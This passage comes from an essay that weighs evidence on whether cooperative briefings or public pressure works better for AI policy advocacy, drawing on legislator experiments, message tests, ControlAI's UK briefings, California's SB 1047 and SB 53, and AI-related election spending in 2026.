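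The experiment provides much less evidence about what the meetings achieved. Only nine members signed on as cosponsors of the bill during the study, and the share was the same in each group. Kalla and Broockman warn that nine is too few to show whether access changed anyone's position.

The result may not apply to every kind of request. For *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to local governments in five US states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. Officials are legally required to answer such requests, whereas a member of Congress can refuse a meeting for any reason.

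### Giving legislators information

The best experimental evidence for cooperative work comes from a state legislature in the American South, where Adam Zelizer worked for a caucus and briefed about 75 legislators on real bills. He said in the Niskanen Center's *policymakers follow informed expertise* that he prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator. This let him compare support for a bill between legislators who had been briefed on it and those who had not.

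*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) found that briefings influenced which bills legislators supported. Support for a bill is closer to a policy result than a meeting or a signature is. But the briefings came from a group that legislators already knew, and most of the bills were probably less controversial than a law that could delay an AI company's next product.

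For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the rest only described the think tank. Expert information raised engagement with the emails by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 3% of offices had responded to the plain email, a 34% increase would bring that to only about 4%. An ethical argument did as well as an economic one, which suggests that advocates don't need to present their moral reasons as economic ones.

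*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that narratives could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies, so a story that gets an email opened may not help win a vote.

### Messages to the public

Campaigners who go to the public have to decide whether to talk about extinction or about something more familiar. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and saw each message about three times on average.

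Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but it ranked fourth in their results among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages but doesn't measure whether they change what people think or do. A message about extinction could come last and still persuade someone to phone a senator. The leading theme also had a weakness, because people in focus groups cared about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely saw the issue as a reason for political action. The researchers work for advocacy and communications organisations, some of which have an interest in selling new messages.

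The survey also came before the summer of 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people struggle to engage with dangers they have never experienced. They say *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, succeeded because its audience knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. By the same reasoning, warnings about losing control of AI should work better now that agents have broken into real computers.

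*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on messages that the research firm Engagious played in July and August to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The message that worked with all four groups started with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and only then turned to future catastrophes. This is only a hint of what works, because focus groups are small and these had no comparison group.

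A 2025 experiment by Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, and his colleagues found that negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased Americans' support for regulating AI. It made little difference whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist. This is useful to campaigners against data centres, but voters who worry about electricity use may not care whether anyone audits models for dangerous abilities.

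### ControlAI's results in Westminster

By February 2026 ControlAI had given its 140 introductory briefings, and more than 100 parliamentarians had supported its statement. If all the supporters had come from those briefings, the share who signed would be:

100 ÷ 140 ≈ 71%

The true share may be lower, because a colleague or a news story could have persuaded some of them to sign without a briefing. Politicians who agree to a meeting are also likely to be more interested than those who ignore the email, so the figure cannot be used to predict how the rest of Parliament would respond.

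Even a perfect count would not measure an effect on policy. A backbencher risks little by signing, and signatories ask only for binding rules that the government had already promised. Some supporters went further, and the peers' questions in January 2026 put the government's position on superintelligence on the record. But the measures Andy Burnham announced in November followed a warning from the AI Security Institute, and none of them is the law the signatories asked for.

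ControlAI could easily learn more about whether its briefings work. It wants to brief every MP eventually, so it could draw lots to decide which of the remaining MPs to approach first. After six months, it could compare the questions, speeches and votes of 200 MPs it had approached with those of 200 it had not. Some of the second group would hear about the campaign from colleagues, which would make the effect look smaller than it was, but the test would still be much better than counting signatures.

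### California's two bills

California came closest to trying the same law twice. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No limit on release |
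| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut a model down completely | No such duty |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor | None |
| Safety plans | Had to write, follow and publish one | Large developers have to write, follow and publish one |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Penalties | Could reach 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation that caused harm | Up to $1 million per violation |

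OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Anthropic negotiated changes to the bill instead. In August 2024 Wiener accepted many of its suggestions, dropping a planned state agency for advanced models and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both chambers passed the bill comfortably.

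Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He asked a group of experts for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised the bill. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built SB 53 around those ideas and later removed a requirement for outside audits. Anthropic endorsed it that September. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European rules instead, and trade groups still opposed the bill. But the companies fought SB 53 less fiercely than they had fought SB 1047.

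We can't tell from California's two bills whether cooperation works better than confrontation, because the content of the bill and the politics changed along with the tactics. Wiener based the second bill on the report of the governor's own experts, but it was also much weaker, so companies had less reason to resist it. By then the Trump administration had dropped Biden's AI rules, and the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against blocking state AI laws. Nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed the strong bill in 2025, or the weak one in 2024.

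SB 1047 was not purely confrontational either, as its amendments show. It may also have helped SB 53 by making the governor look for an alternative he could accept. Simpson and colleagues found that radical demands did little to improve the public's view of moderate groups, but a governor who has just vetoed a popular bill is in a different position from a survey respondent. The veto also supports Charbel-Raphael's advice to concentrate on whoever makes the final decision, because the bill failed despite large majorities in both chambers.

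### Election spending in 2026

Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports candidates friendly to AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million, mainly on state elections. The AI industry did not have one position, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of a network that supports candidates who favour regulation. These figures are for money raised or promised.

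Both networks spent heavily on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future tried to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's law on advanced AI models, and Public First tried to elect him. Leicht puts the spending for Bores at $19 million. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had been expected to win from the start.

The result therefore doesn't show that Leading the Future can defeat whoever it chooses. Its attacks raised Bores's profile and drew national attention to technology companies' money in elections. Some in Public First's camp think the group had to respond anyway, because its opponents would otherwise have gained a reputation for ending careers. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political committee, had earned that kind of reputation in 2024, and politicians may give in to a committee they fear before it spends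 anything.

The two sides' election spending may have partly cancelled out, and it may also have made politicians more reluctant to discuss AI. Leicht reports that congressional leaders encouraged members not to take a position, and that many early donors were unhappy to be paying for an expensive stalemate.

Pressure on sitting politicians may have worked better. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Lori Trahan over state AI laws, including one that ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, by November Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill written with the Republican Jay Obernolte, to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. The advertisements may have helped to win this concession, but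 they may also have helped to lose Obernolte's support. Democrats had also just won the House, however, which gave Trahan a good reason to ask for more even without the advertisements.

The midterm exit polls suggest that avoiding AI was a mistake. An NBC poll found that for more than half of voters, in the words of Lau and colleagues, AI and data centres "weighed heavily on their choice of candidates". They think voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to act. The poll shows that voters cared about these issues, but not what they wanted lawmakers to do, so it doesn't establish a mandate for any particular policy. A voter angry about a data centre next door, one afraid of losing control of AI, and one who wanted more data centres and the jobs they bring could all have given the same answer.

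People can also call an issue important when a pollster mentions it, even if they don't rank it above other issues. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Concern has probably grown since then, but we cannot tell by how much from these two results, because they come from different questions and populations.

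### Why the cases are hard to interpret

Comparing the success rates of different tactics can mislead, because advocates choose tactics to suit their opportunities. A group with a friend in the ministry will probably write memos, while one that the minister refuses to meet may hold a protest. For example, friendly governments might adopt 40% of proposed reforms and hostile ones 10%, whatever advocates do. If every group advised the friendly governments and protested against the hostile ones, private advice would appear four times as effective as protest, even though neither had any effect.

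Missing records make insider work harder to evaluate. Charbel-Raphael guesses that 90% of the policy work inside administrations is largely invisible. When he published a list of important results of insider work, a reader who works in French AI policy doubted that CeSIA had caused the ones he partly credited to it. He then edited the essay to say that CeSIA had not been in most of the rooms where those decisions were made. That correction depended on a reader who happened to know the field. Private failures are even less likely to become public, so anyone who counts known cases will tend to overrate insider work. The evidence on public campaigns has a different bias. Everyone can see both the campaign and the law that followed, so it's easy to assume that the campaign caused the law.

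The events of 2026 also make it hard to isolate the effect of any one kind of advocacy. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches came to light in the same months that ControlAI was briefing legislators, political committees were buying advertisements, and Senate Democrats began asking for a select committee on AI. A legislator who changed position that autumn might have been responding to any or all of these. Asking legislators why they changed position would help only a little, since politicians tend to say that the facts persuaded them and rarely credit attack advertisements.

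### When each approach does better

Cooperative advice looks most promising when a legislator has no firm view and has little to lose by acting. Zelizer's briefings suggest that information can change such a legislator's position, and many members of Congress are still undecided about the details of AI policy. Advice is less likely to be enough when acting would anger a rich industry or a committee chair, because the legislator may already understand the argument but have more to lose by agreeing with it.

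Pressure makes more sense then, provided the target can grant the demand. Trahan could rewrite her bill, but attacking a backbencher who has no say over a law mostly makes an enemy. The demand also has to be specific enough that everyone can tell whether the politician has met it. The experiments offer little support for breaking the law or damaging property, because the group that does it loses far more support than its moderate allies gain.

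The two approaches probably work best together when pressure creates a need for a solution and a trusted adviser has one ready. SB 53 fits this pattern, since an earlier bill that Newsom would not sign led him to ask experts for one he might accept. Different organisations can do the two jobs, so that an adviser doesn't have to attack an official and then offer to help them, but the organisations need to talk to each other. If campaigners had known which concessions Obernolte would accept on state laws, they could have pressed Trahan for those first and might have kept a Republican on the bill.
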